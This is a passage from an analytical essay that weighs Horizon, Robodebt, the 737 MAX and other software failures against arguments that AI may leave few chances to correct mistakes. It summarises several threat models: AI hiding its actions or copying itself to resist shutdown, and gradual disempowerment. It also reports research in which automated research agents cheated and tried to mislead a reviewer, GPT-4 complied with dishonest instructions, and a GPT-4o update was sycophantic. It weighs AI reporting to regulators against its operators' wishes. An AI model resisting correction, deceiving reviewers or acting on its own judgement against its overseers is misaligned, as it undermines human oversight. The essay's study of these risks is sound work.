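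A fairer sample would include faults regardless of how they turned out. For Horizon, a researcher could take every entry in Fujitsu's error logs and record how long the repair took, whether anyone told the affected branches, and whether the Post Office used their figures against a subpostmaster in the meantime. A similar study of aviation could use the FAA's published orders to repair aircraft, many of which concern faults that never caused a crash. Both sources would still omit faults that nobody recorded.

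## Do these cases support the claim that AI leaves few chances to correct mistakes?

In all seven cases, somebody eventually corrected the fault, usually after the organisation had passed up earlier chances. Some people who study AI expect that a serious mistake with a very capable system would leave few chances to correct it, perhaps only one.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave this claim its best-known form in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that researchers have to succeed at alignment, the work of making an AI's goals acceptable to people, on the "first critical try". This is when someone first runs a system that could kill everyone and would do so if its goals were wrong. Researchers can learn from weaker systems before then, but nobody would survive to learn from a failure on that try. He thought the problem was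 soluble, and that with unlimited retries people would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the argument for general readers in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

A mistake with AI might leave no second chance for two separate reasons. The AI might resist correction, for example by hiding what it was doing or copying itself to other computers, or the harm might be impossible to undo even without resistance. Discussions often treat these as one reason because an AI that killed everyone would involve both, but one of Yudkowsky's examples involves no resistance.

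*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, describes the loss of Viking 1, a NASA lander on Mars. In November 1982 NASA sent the lander a software update to help with its failing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the lander's antenna, so the lander could no longer receive updates, and NASA never regained contact. The engineers had sensibly made the software correctable from Earth, but this mistake disabled their means of correcting it. The failure was permanent even though the lander had no aims and was not acting against them.

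Joe Carlsmith's 2022 report on power-seeking AI discusses resistance to correction. In the report, "correction" means noticing that an AI is gaining power in unintended ways and stopping it, which is narrower than repairing faulty software. A laboratory that catches an AI opening a Bitcoin wallet can shut it down, but an AI that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers might be very hard to remove. Carlsmith thought people might well manage to correct such systems, but he didn't think they could count on it. His 2024 essay, *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, ties the critical try to the first point, if there is one, at which AIs could disempower humanity if they tried.

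### Learning from failures that people survive

Yudkowsky's critics answer that people can learn a great deal before that point, and a LessWrong discussion of his 2026 essay collects several of their replies. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expected people to learn a lot from experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks pointed out that AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to iterate. Carlsmith's essay adds that complex projects sometimes work the first time. The moon landing did, because engineers had first worked in safer conditions similar enough to the real ones.

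Yudkowsky accepts that people learn from weaker systems but doubts that they will learn enough. An AI that can't overpower anyone has good reason to behave well, so its good behaviour may be little evidence of what it would do if it could. He compares this to judging whether someone can be trusted with a billion dollars by lending them ten. The two sides disagree mainly about how well lessons from safe systems apply to dangerous ones, and neither has a measurement that would settle the question.

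The seven cases can't settle that either, but they bear on an assumption in the critics' reply, that people who receive a lesson will act on it. One LessWrong commenter suggested that an AI attempting a takeover would also get only one try, so it might well fail the first time and give everyone a warning. Another doubted that a failed attempt would lead people to prevent later ones permanently. The 737 MAX gives that doubt some support. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated how many more crashes an uncorrected MCAS would cause, yet airlines kept flying the aircraft, and a second one crashed months later. However, an AI openly trying to seize power would be a much clearer warning than a crash with several possible causes.

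Carlsmith gave several reasons to doubt that warnings would be enough. People may recognise a problem without being able to solve it, or correct only the behaviour they can see. If developers penalise an AI for lying, for example, they may teach it to avoid only the lies they would detect. A more capable AI would also be better at predicting what people will catch, so warnings could become rarer as the danger grew. Some developers might also go ahead despite the warnings, because they thought the risk was lower than others did or wanted the profit.

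Robodebt offers a human parallel to the worry about visible behaviour. In 2017 officials worked on the online system's problems but kept averaging people's income, and the improvements probably made the scheme easier to defend. But the officials chose what to repair, whereas Carlsmith worried that developers might be unable to tell whether a repair had worked.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with most of this view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), they argue that people will still be able to control AI much as they control other technology, with tools such as audits, monitoring and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold. They think the risks come mostly from how organisations use AI, and that organisations adopt it slowly in work where errors could do serious harm.

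They answer an old thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. They argue that such a system would have had to work reliably in less important jobs well before anyone gave it that much power. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, the result would be "immediate shutdown and redesign". They also regard an AI that pretends to be safe as an engineering problem, and say better AI will help people detect it. On this view, AI mostly fails the way other software does, and people correct it by trying again.

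OpenAI's rollback of the flattering GPT-4o update fits this description well. Robodebt doesn't. It also had a trial period, but averaging became routine during the 2015 pilot and the government extended the scheme anyway. A pilot only catches a fault if the people running it treat the fault as a failure, and Human Services judged Robodebt largely by the number of reviews and the money saved. Boeing's simulator test of November 2012 did produce a result that counted as catastrophic, but the aircraft still entered service.

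Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this, because they don't claim that organisations correct themselves unaided. They write that companies have often neglected safety when the harm fell on others, citing the early American meatpacking, mining and steamboat industries. Regulation ended this neglect by making companies pay for the harm. The Post Office and the welfare agencies were in a similar position. Subpostmasters couldn't choose a different accounting system, and people on benefits couldn't take their claims to another department, so neither organisation lost customers when its software was wrong. The normal-technology view would therefore predict trouble in these cases unless someone regulated them well.

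The 737 MAX fits the prediction less well, because Boeing had a strong competitor and a specialised regulator. The paper uses aviation as an example of regulation that works, and the industry's long-run record is good evidence for this. The paper also accepts that regulators have responded slowly to social media, where it is hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm. Horizon's faults were similarly hard to prove.

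Others dispute that AI is a normal technology. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against six of the essay's theses, including that people will be slow to adopt advanced AI and that they can control it sufficiently without aligning it. Another reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Evidence from accounting software can't settle this dispute, because if advanced AI pursues and protects goals of its own, even an organisation that corrected every ordinary bug within a week might fail to correct it.

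### How far the cases count against the premise

At first, the seven cases seem to be good evidence that people get plenty of chances to correct mistakes. The faults kept reappearing in new complaints, court cases or crashes, and the software did nothing to prevent its own correction. When people with authority finally decided to act, they could ground the 737 MAX or withdraw the exam grades in a day, and they ended all the harmful practices.

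This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who expects many recoverable failures at lower levels of capability. All seven systems were far below the level he is worried about. He also warns against assuming that the whole can recover because its parts can. The 346 people on the two flights had no second chance, although the airline industry did. Similarly, humanity could survive any number of local failures and still be destroyed by a later one.

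The cases don't support the idea that AI will resist correction. Horizon's faults lasted about 20 years because people defended the system, so the Post Office scandal is evidence about how people behave and doesn't show how hard a misaligned AI would be to shut down.

### When delay does the work of resistance

The cases support the weaker claim that people can have many chances to correct a mistake and use none of them for years. If the harm became irreversible during those years, the result would be the same as if the software had resisted correction. This is an inference, and a case about accounting software can't show whether harm from AI would become irreversible in that time.

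The claim is more about time than the number of tries. A LessWrong commenter illustrated the difference with an asteroid heading for Earth. People face a deadline if they have time to send one mission, see what happens and send another. They face a critical try if their only defence is a shield near Earth that they can't test until the asteroid arrives. Another commenter described Yudkowsky's examples as systems that drift off course faster than anyone can steer them back. When software doesn't resist correction, an organisation that ignores warnings about it faces a deadline and is slow to correct the problem.

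Yudkowsky treated the deadline as a separate problem. In *AGI Ruin* he supposed that within two years of the leading developer becoming able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. He thought a time limit would be a terrible threat by historical standards even if researchers could retry safely as often as they liked.

People corrected three of the seven systems less than two years after the first recorded warning: Michigan's automatic fraud findings, England's exam algorithm and the GPT-4o update. If some harm had become irreversible at two years, a deadline chosen only for illustration, the other four corrections would have come too late. With a ten-year deadline, only Horizon's would have. Seven notorious cases are weak evidence about organisations in general, but correction took anywhere from days to two decades, so whether institutions are fast enough depends heavily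 on the length of the deadline.

Carlsmith's report offers climate change as a larger example of delay. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments were holding high-level discussions of it by the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. Carbon dioxide doesn't resist correction, but emissions continued, and many of the people and companies responsible had reasons to deny or play down the problem. Carlsmith also gives examples of restraint. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors, perhaps fewer than they should have, and people have mostly avoided cloning humans.

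Some AI developers already plan to rely on correction. *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), an essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, argues that even if nobody can solve alignment, developers can catch and fix misalignment in early AGI systems. The plan depends on developers both detecting problems and acting on what they find. OpenAI's testers noticed something odd about the GPT-4o update before its release, but the company went ahead with it anyway.

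Comparing AI developers to the Post Office is unfair in one respect. Post Office managers didn't go to prison when Horizon was wrong, whereas an AI that killed everyone would also kill its developers, which gives them a strong personal reason to take warnings seriously. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that at least one developer does respond to warnings. However, self-preservation motivates only people who believe they are in danger. NASA's managers surely wanted the Challenger crew to live, but they had come to accept damage to the O-rings as normal.

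### Ten chances

Counting chances can give a misleading sense of safety. Suppose an organisation gets ten chances to correct a fault and takes each with a probability of 0.2, whatever happened before. The probability that it misses all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, so it will probably correct the fault even though it ignores four warnings out of five.

Now suppose that half of all organisations take each chance with a probability of 40 per cent and the other half never do. On average, the first chance still leads to a correction 20 per cent of the time. But almost all of the responsive organisations correct the fault, while none of the others do, so the overall risk of no correction is 50 per cent. The risk is also high if each refusal makes the next one more likely, for example because the organisation would have more to answer for. If the probability of correction starts at 20 per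 cent and halves after every missed chance, the risk is 65 per cent.

| How organisations respond | Risk of no correction after 10 chances | After 20 chances |
|---|---|---|
| All take each chance with probability 0.2 | 11% | 1% |
| Half take each chance with probability 0.4, half never do | 50% | 50% |
| Probability starts at 0.2 and halves after each miss | 65% | 65% |

Doubling the number of chances almost removes the risk in the first row and hardly changes it in the other two. Several misses should also worry people more in the second row than in the first. In the first, an organisation that has missed five chances has a 33 per cent probability of missing the next five. In the second, the probability is 93 per cent, because most organisations that have missed five never respond.

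Robodebt's officials missed about ten chances to correct the scheme, from the warnings by lawyers and policy staff in late 2014 to the new secretary's question in 2018. These chances were clearly not independent, since the same department's lawyers and managers received many of the warnings, and each time they had more savings to protect. But one case can't show that the second or third row describes organisations generally. If every organisation behaved as in the first row, about one in nine would still miss ten chances in a row, and those are the ones an inquiry would investigate.

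"Never" is also too strong for any of the seven cases. The Post Office accepted that Horizon was unreliable, though only after it lost in court. The table does not include corrections forced by outsiders. If outsiders act in time and force a correction in four out of five cases where the organisation has missed every chance, the risk in the second row falls from 50 to 10 per cent, a much larger reduction than ten more internal warnings would bring.

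### Losing control gradually

Some writers describe futures in which AI does lasting damage slowly, with plenty of visible warnings. Christiano, who thinks people will learn a lot from trial and error, described one in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). He argued that machine learning makes people better at achieving what they can measure, which may not be what they want. For example, a police force can reduce reported crime without preventing any. As AI systems take over more decisions and push harder on such measures, people may gradually lose the ability to understand what is happening or to change direction. This scenario does not depend on AI systems seeking influence for themselves, which he described separately. Robodebt was a small example, because its reported savings looked excellent while the debts were unlawful.

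Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) made a related argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes, votes and attention. If AI replaced human labour in one area after another, these institutions would need people less and have less reason to serve them. Changes in one area could also weaken people's position in others, for example if companies used wealth from automation to influence politics. People might eventually be unable to regain their influence, even if no AI had tried to take it.

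Unlike the software cases, this argument offers a way that delay could become irreversible without any resistance from software, but it is hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about gradual harms such as inequality, job losses and concentrated power than about a takeover, but they think these harms are unlikely to be existential. Another objection is that if AI systems did what their users wanted, people could ask them for warnings and advice, and voters who saw their influence shrinking could act while they still had some. The usual answer is that even if everyone saw the problem, anyone who held back alone might be at a disadvantage. A company that kept its human staff, for example, might lose business to one that did not.

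The seven cases offer limited evidence for either side. They show that organisations can go on harming people who have little power over them, such as subpostmasters and people on benefits. But they also show those people winning with the help of lawyers, journalists and politicians who still had reasons to care about them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which those reasons have weakened, so the successes of 2019 are weak evidence about what would happen in that world.

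### Does the argument need outside bodies to fail?

Courts, regulators and the public forced most of the corrections. Only Michigan's agency and OpenAI stopped their systems on their own initiative, and OpenAI did so after users complained.

Yudkowsky's version of the few-chances premise doesn't depend on these bodies failing. If an AI could kill everyone and had the wrong goals, even a regulator that acted within a week would be too late. Good regulators could help only by preventing anyone from building or running it. The weaker version does depend on outsiders failing, or at least acting too late. In the seven cases outsiders always stepped in eventually, though sometimes very late, so anyone who relies on the weaker version has to explain why AI would be different.

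AI may leave few chances to correct mistakes partly because it has many developers. One company made the MAX, and a few regulators could ground the whole fleet. Many companies and governments could develop dangerous AI, and one uncorrected mistake might be enough to cause a disaster. If five developers each had a 10 per cent risk of never correcting a serious fault, and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one would never correct it would be 41 per cent. If an outside body could correct 80 per cent of the faults each developer missed, that chance would fall to about 10 per cent. But AI developers work in several countries, so no single regulator could cover them all.

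Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to divide regulation among several agencies, so that a failure by any one of them matters less. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they argue that governments can make society more resilient to AI without extraordinary measures such as restricting what companies may release. They also discuss why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. That reluctance is a problem for their approach, much as ignored warnings are a problem for people who expect to learn from small failures.

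Outsiders also can't act on a fault until they hear about it. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the duty has important limits and that some incidents could go unreported. It cites OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal as an example of the danger. A stricter reporting rule would shorten waits like Australia's 12 weeks, though somebody would still have to act on the reports.

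## Would more capable AI make institutions better or worse at correcting faults?

Regulators who receive more incident reports will need more people, or software, to read them. Language models can already sort complaints, search evidence and repair some faults in other AI systems. But organisations can use the same models to answer complaints, and to do work that an official might have refused. Research has mostly tested one step of correction at a time, in settings very different from the Post Office or Boeing, so applying it to cases like theirs is an inference.

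### Complaints written with AI

Someone who notices a fault has to describe it to a person who might act, and a chatbot can help with that. Shin, Kim and Shin, in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, analysed 1,134,512 complaints that Americans sent to the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau between 2015 and 2024. The use of language models rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared, and the researchers estimate that using one raised the chance of a favourable outcome by 6.9 percentage points. Because people who use a chatbot may differ from those who don't, they used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects whether someone uses a chatbot but should not otherwise affect the result.

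Ombudsman Western Australia also advises agencies that AI can help vulnerable people put a complaint into words. But chatbots can invent laws and past decisions. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints* reports that in a small sample of British cases, up to a third of the replies to the service's initial assessments seemed to be written largely by AI. Some were helpful, but others took staff a long time to check, which delays everyone's case.

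A better complaint may still correct only one person's case. Human Services refunded the person who won before Terry Carney but kept averaging other people's income. An organisation could use AI to do this at scale, sending each complainant a polite, fluent explanation and perhaps a small refund before they looked for others with the same problem. A Post Office with such a system might have treated subpostmasters better and kept Horizon's faults hidden for longer. This is speculation, but the approach would be cheap and would not require anyone to lie.

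### Finding a common cause

Some aggregation doesn't need advanced AI. NHS England's *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns* (2025) describes a warning system based on cumulative sum control charts, a statistical method that children's heart services already used to detect trends in rare, serious events. In one common version, an analyst subtracts a fixed allowance from each month's count and adds the result to a running total. The total resets to zero if it would go negative and triggers an alarm if it gets too high.

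The invented company with 14,000 branches could have used such a chart. It normally has about 1.2 serious shortfalls a month, and the faulty software raises this to 5.8. If the allowance is 3 and the alarm sounds at 6, the total is rarely above zero in a normal year. The fault makes the total grow by about 2.8 a month, so it passes 6 in the third month. The real Post Office could have kept such a chart on paper when Horizon arrived, so a lack of technology doesn't explain why it missed the pattern.

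Language models could let institutions group complaints by what people wrote. The UK government plans to use AI to search hospital databases for patterns of abuse, injuries and deaths. Apolitical's *AI powered citizen feedback analysis for public service improvement* describes how Brazil's federal ombudsman, which had relied mainly on numbers, now uses a language model to sort public comments into themes. The text of complaints may help explain a rise in shortfalls that staff can see from a count. Horizon's receipts and payments mismatch appeared only when a user cancelled at a particular screen and then rolled over. A model might have found this pattern in helpline notes if the staff who took the calls had recorded it.

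### Auditing code and reading evidence

AI that audits code is best suited to finding bugs like Horizon's. It would not have flagged Robodebt's income averaging unless somebody also gave it the Social Security Act and asked whether the specification was lawful.

An AI auditor may also trust the wrong source. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tests whether language models looking for security flaws rely too heavily, as people sometimes do, on assurances from a static-analysis program, which examines code without running it. It also tests remedies similar to those tested on people, such as making the auditor commit to an answer first.

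The same tools could help with disclosure, the prosecution's duty to give defendants material that might help them. In July 2026 the Home Office announced in *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* that the British government would legislate to let police use AI to review and summarise evidence. The present guidance dates from 1996 and requires officers to summarise every potentially relevant file by hand, although an average fraud case now contains over four million documents. The government hopes to extend tools that write these summaries to all police forces in 2027.

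Such a tool could have searched Fujitsu's error logs for every branch with a duplicated transaction. That would have helped a prosecutor who wanted to find the faults, but the Post Office already knew of bugs it did not disclose. The police will also run the new tools themselves. The Home Office plans a national forum to oversee them, with members from the police, the judiciary, prosecutors and government, but its announcement did not mention defence lawyers. A defendant given only a summary of a log cannot tell what was left out.

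### When staff defer to the machine

Many organisations promise that a person will check what their software produces. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, makes this check weaker than it sounds.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions, most of them difficult. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers chose the suggestions from answers that language models had generated in advance, varying the share that were right from 53 to 100 per cent.

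The chatbots helped overall. Caseworkers who worked alone got 49 per cent of the answers right, compared with 70 per cent for those with suggestions, and even the least accurate chatbots raised the average by 8 points. The effect of wrong suggestions appears in the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw one:

| Suggestion | All 35 questions (% right) | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
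| None | 38.0 | 75.0 | 22.4 |
| Correct | 72.9 | 85.4 | 67.7 |
| Incorrect | 18.5 | 29.7 | 13.2 |

Only four of these questions were easy, so that column is less certain. Across all 35 questions, a chatbot that was right a little over a third of the time would leave average accuracy unchanged, and a better one would raise it. A manager who looked only at the average would then conclude that the system worked. But when the chatbot was wrong, the caseworkers were only about half as likely to answer correctly as they would have been without it. Correcting faults depends on their accuracy in these cases, because someone has to catch the system's mistakes. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were also almost unrelated to its true accuracy (the correlation was 0.04).

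Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of ChatGPT's six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent, against 84.9 per cent for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment.

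Experience seems to help people catch AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. If AI takes over routine work, fewer people may gain that experience. The experiment didn't test this, because it compared people who already differed in experience.

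Results from ordinary work are more reassuring. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, whereas many of the nine used online workers with little reason to take care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found that doctors' notes were almost indistinguishable whether or not the chatbot had assisted with the consultation. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying it, but it doesn't show how they would have reacted to a serious error.

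The design of the check also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment with 2,784 people, those who had to correct the AI errors they flagged became more likely to accept wrong suggestions, while people sceptical of AI caught more errors. This supports the worry about CSG's proposal in Michigan, under which an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the computer but not to agree with it. More encouragingly, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors used ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors. The half who saw its general accuracy record and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on three other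 AI models, scored 7.6 points higher than the rest.

None of these experiments tested judges or juries, whose deference could matter more than a caseworker's because English criminal courts already presume that a computer was working properly.

### Repairing the fault

AI can now make some repairs itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to remove ten kinds of bad behaviour from language models, including deception and the sycophancy that spoiled the GPT-4o update. The research came from Anthropic and its fellows programme, and the agents ran on the company's Claude Opus 4.8. Teams of five agents worked for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, testing each on a small model for about half an hour, and building on those that scored best.

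Each behaviour had three to five tests. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these results. A method that closed 60 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third would have an arithmetic mean of 40 per cent but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving the model on only one or two tests.

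For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight human safety researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the behaviours, and the agents overtook the best of these ideas after about six hours on average. The agents had an advantage in this comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

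The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. An AI monitor caught them, though Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more determined to cheat could be harder to detect.

The agents could work only because somebody had already measured the fault. OpenAI's checks before the GPT-4o update did not include a test for sycophancy, so an automated researcher would have had no score to improve. Repairs also rarely caused the delay in the seven cases. Fujitsu fixed the receipts and payments bug in about a month, and the Australian government could have stopped averaging at any time. If most of the delay comes before organisations accept that something is wrong, faster repairs will save little time.

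### Instructions that people might refuse

Officials can also correct a bad scheme by declining to carry it out. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) compared how often people and AI agents refuse. It also measured participants' honesty when they rolled a die ten times and reported each result, earning more for higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75 per cent when they had to give a machine exact rules for what to report, and about 15 per cent when they only set a dial between accuracy and profit.

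In a later experiment, 390 people wrote ordinary-language instructions telling a human and an AI how to report on their behalf. Other participants acted as the human agents and could earn a bonus for complying. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, reports that humans complied with 42 per cent of the fully dishonest instructions and GPT-4 with 93 per cent. In a second game, where players could declare less income to avoid a tax that went to the Red Cross, humans complied with 26 per cent of such instructions and GPT-4 with 61 per cent.

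A scheme often needs several people to go along with it. If five people each complied independently at the die-roll rate of 42 per cent, the chance that all five would comply is 0.42⁵, or about 1 per cent. For five AI agents, each complying at 93 per cent, it is 0.93⁵, or about 70 per cent. The chance could be higher if the agents were copies of one model, because they would tend to make the same choice.

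But the 1 per cent figure doesn't fit Robodebt. The participants in the experiments were strangers with a few cents at stake, whereas officials have managers and careers, and most of those who worked on the scheme did what their superiors wanted. Few received an instruction as plain as "cheat". Their situation was more like the dial, because ministers and managers asked for savings and left others to choose the method. A manager who tells an AI system to save money may never learn that it is averaging people's income.

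Officials who complied still left evidence that helped others later. They put objections in emails, and one Centrelink employee went to a journalist. An office run mostly by AI would have fewer such people, and the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe might begin partly in this small way. On the other hand, Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. Kathryn Campbell could have spoken to PwC without leaving a record, whereas an instruction to an AI agent is usually logged, though the organisation may control the log.

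### An AI that refuses or reports

Developers could instead build AI that refuses such work. Köbis and his colleagues tried adding warnings to the instructions for their four models. An explicit ban on misreporting the die roll worked better than a general reminder that dishonesty is unfair, and it worked best at the end of the user's own message. That safeguard is weak in an organisation where the user wants the dishonest result. The models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are now old, so the compliance rates may not hold for current ones.

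An AI can refuse only if it recognises that something is wrong. A model given the Social Security Act could have objected to averaging, as David Mason did in 2014. But after Mark Withnell removed averaging from the description of the plan, a model that read only the new text would have had little to object to. Officials could also have ignored the model's objections, as they ignored their lawyers, or switched to a model that didn't object. In one of the supplementary experiments, people choosing an agent to report their die rolls preferred dishonest agents.

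An organisation would find it harder to ignore a report made to an outsider. AI can report wrongdoing when researchers give it that job and full access to the records, as the monitor that caught the cheating agents did. An AI that decided for itself to contact a regulator would raise other problems, including false alarms. Suppose it reads 100,000 case files, ten of which conceal wrongdoing, and flags nine of those ten along with 1 per cent of the rest. It would send the regulator about 1,009 reports, more than 99 per cent of them false alarms.

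Such an AI would also be acting against the wishes of the people running it, on its own judgement of what is right. Anyone who worries that advanced AI will resist correction has reason to be uneasy about training it to do this, even for a good cause. It might be safer to let the AI refuse and report its concerns to an outside body that the organisation has agreed to in advance and cannot shut down. That body would still need people willing to investigate.

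### Who controls the tool

Institutions sometimes use AI to look for their own mistakes. The US Social Security Administration uses it to flag possible errors in disability decisions (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), and OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records. But an institution that owns the tool can narrow the search, withhold the results or stop looking. More capable software would probably have made Fujitsu's log of known errors more useful to its support staff without letting subpostmasters read it.

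Outsiders with the same tools can do work that once required a large budget. *Complaint upheld*, by the British consumer organisation Which?, describes using a language model to examine complaints that the Financial Ombudsman Service had upheld against insurers. Which? could do this because the ombudsman publishes its decisions. No model could have found Terry Carney's ruling this way, because it was unpublished. Outsiders therefore need the records as well as the tools, so Catherine Holmes's proposal to let independent experts see departments' rules and algorithms may matter more than any improvement in the software.

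More capable AI would probably speed up correction where an institution wants to find its faults, or where the people questioning it have both the AI and the institution's records. If only the institution has them, AI could make a faulty system easier to defend, since the institution could use it to answer every complaint and would need fewer officials who might object. A good chatbot could have helped Lee Castleton write a better letter about his shortfall, but he would also have needed Fujitsu's logs to look for other branches with the same trouble before his trial.
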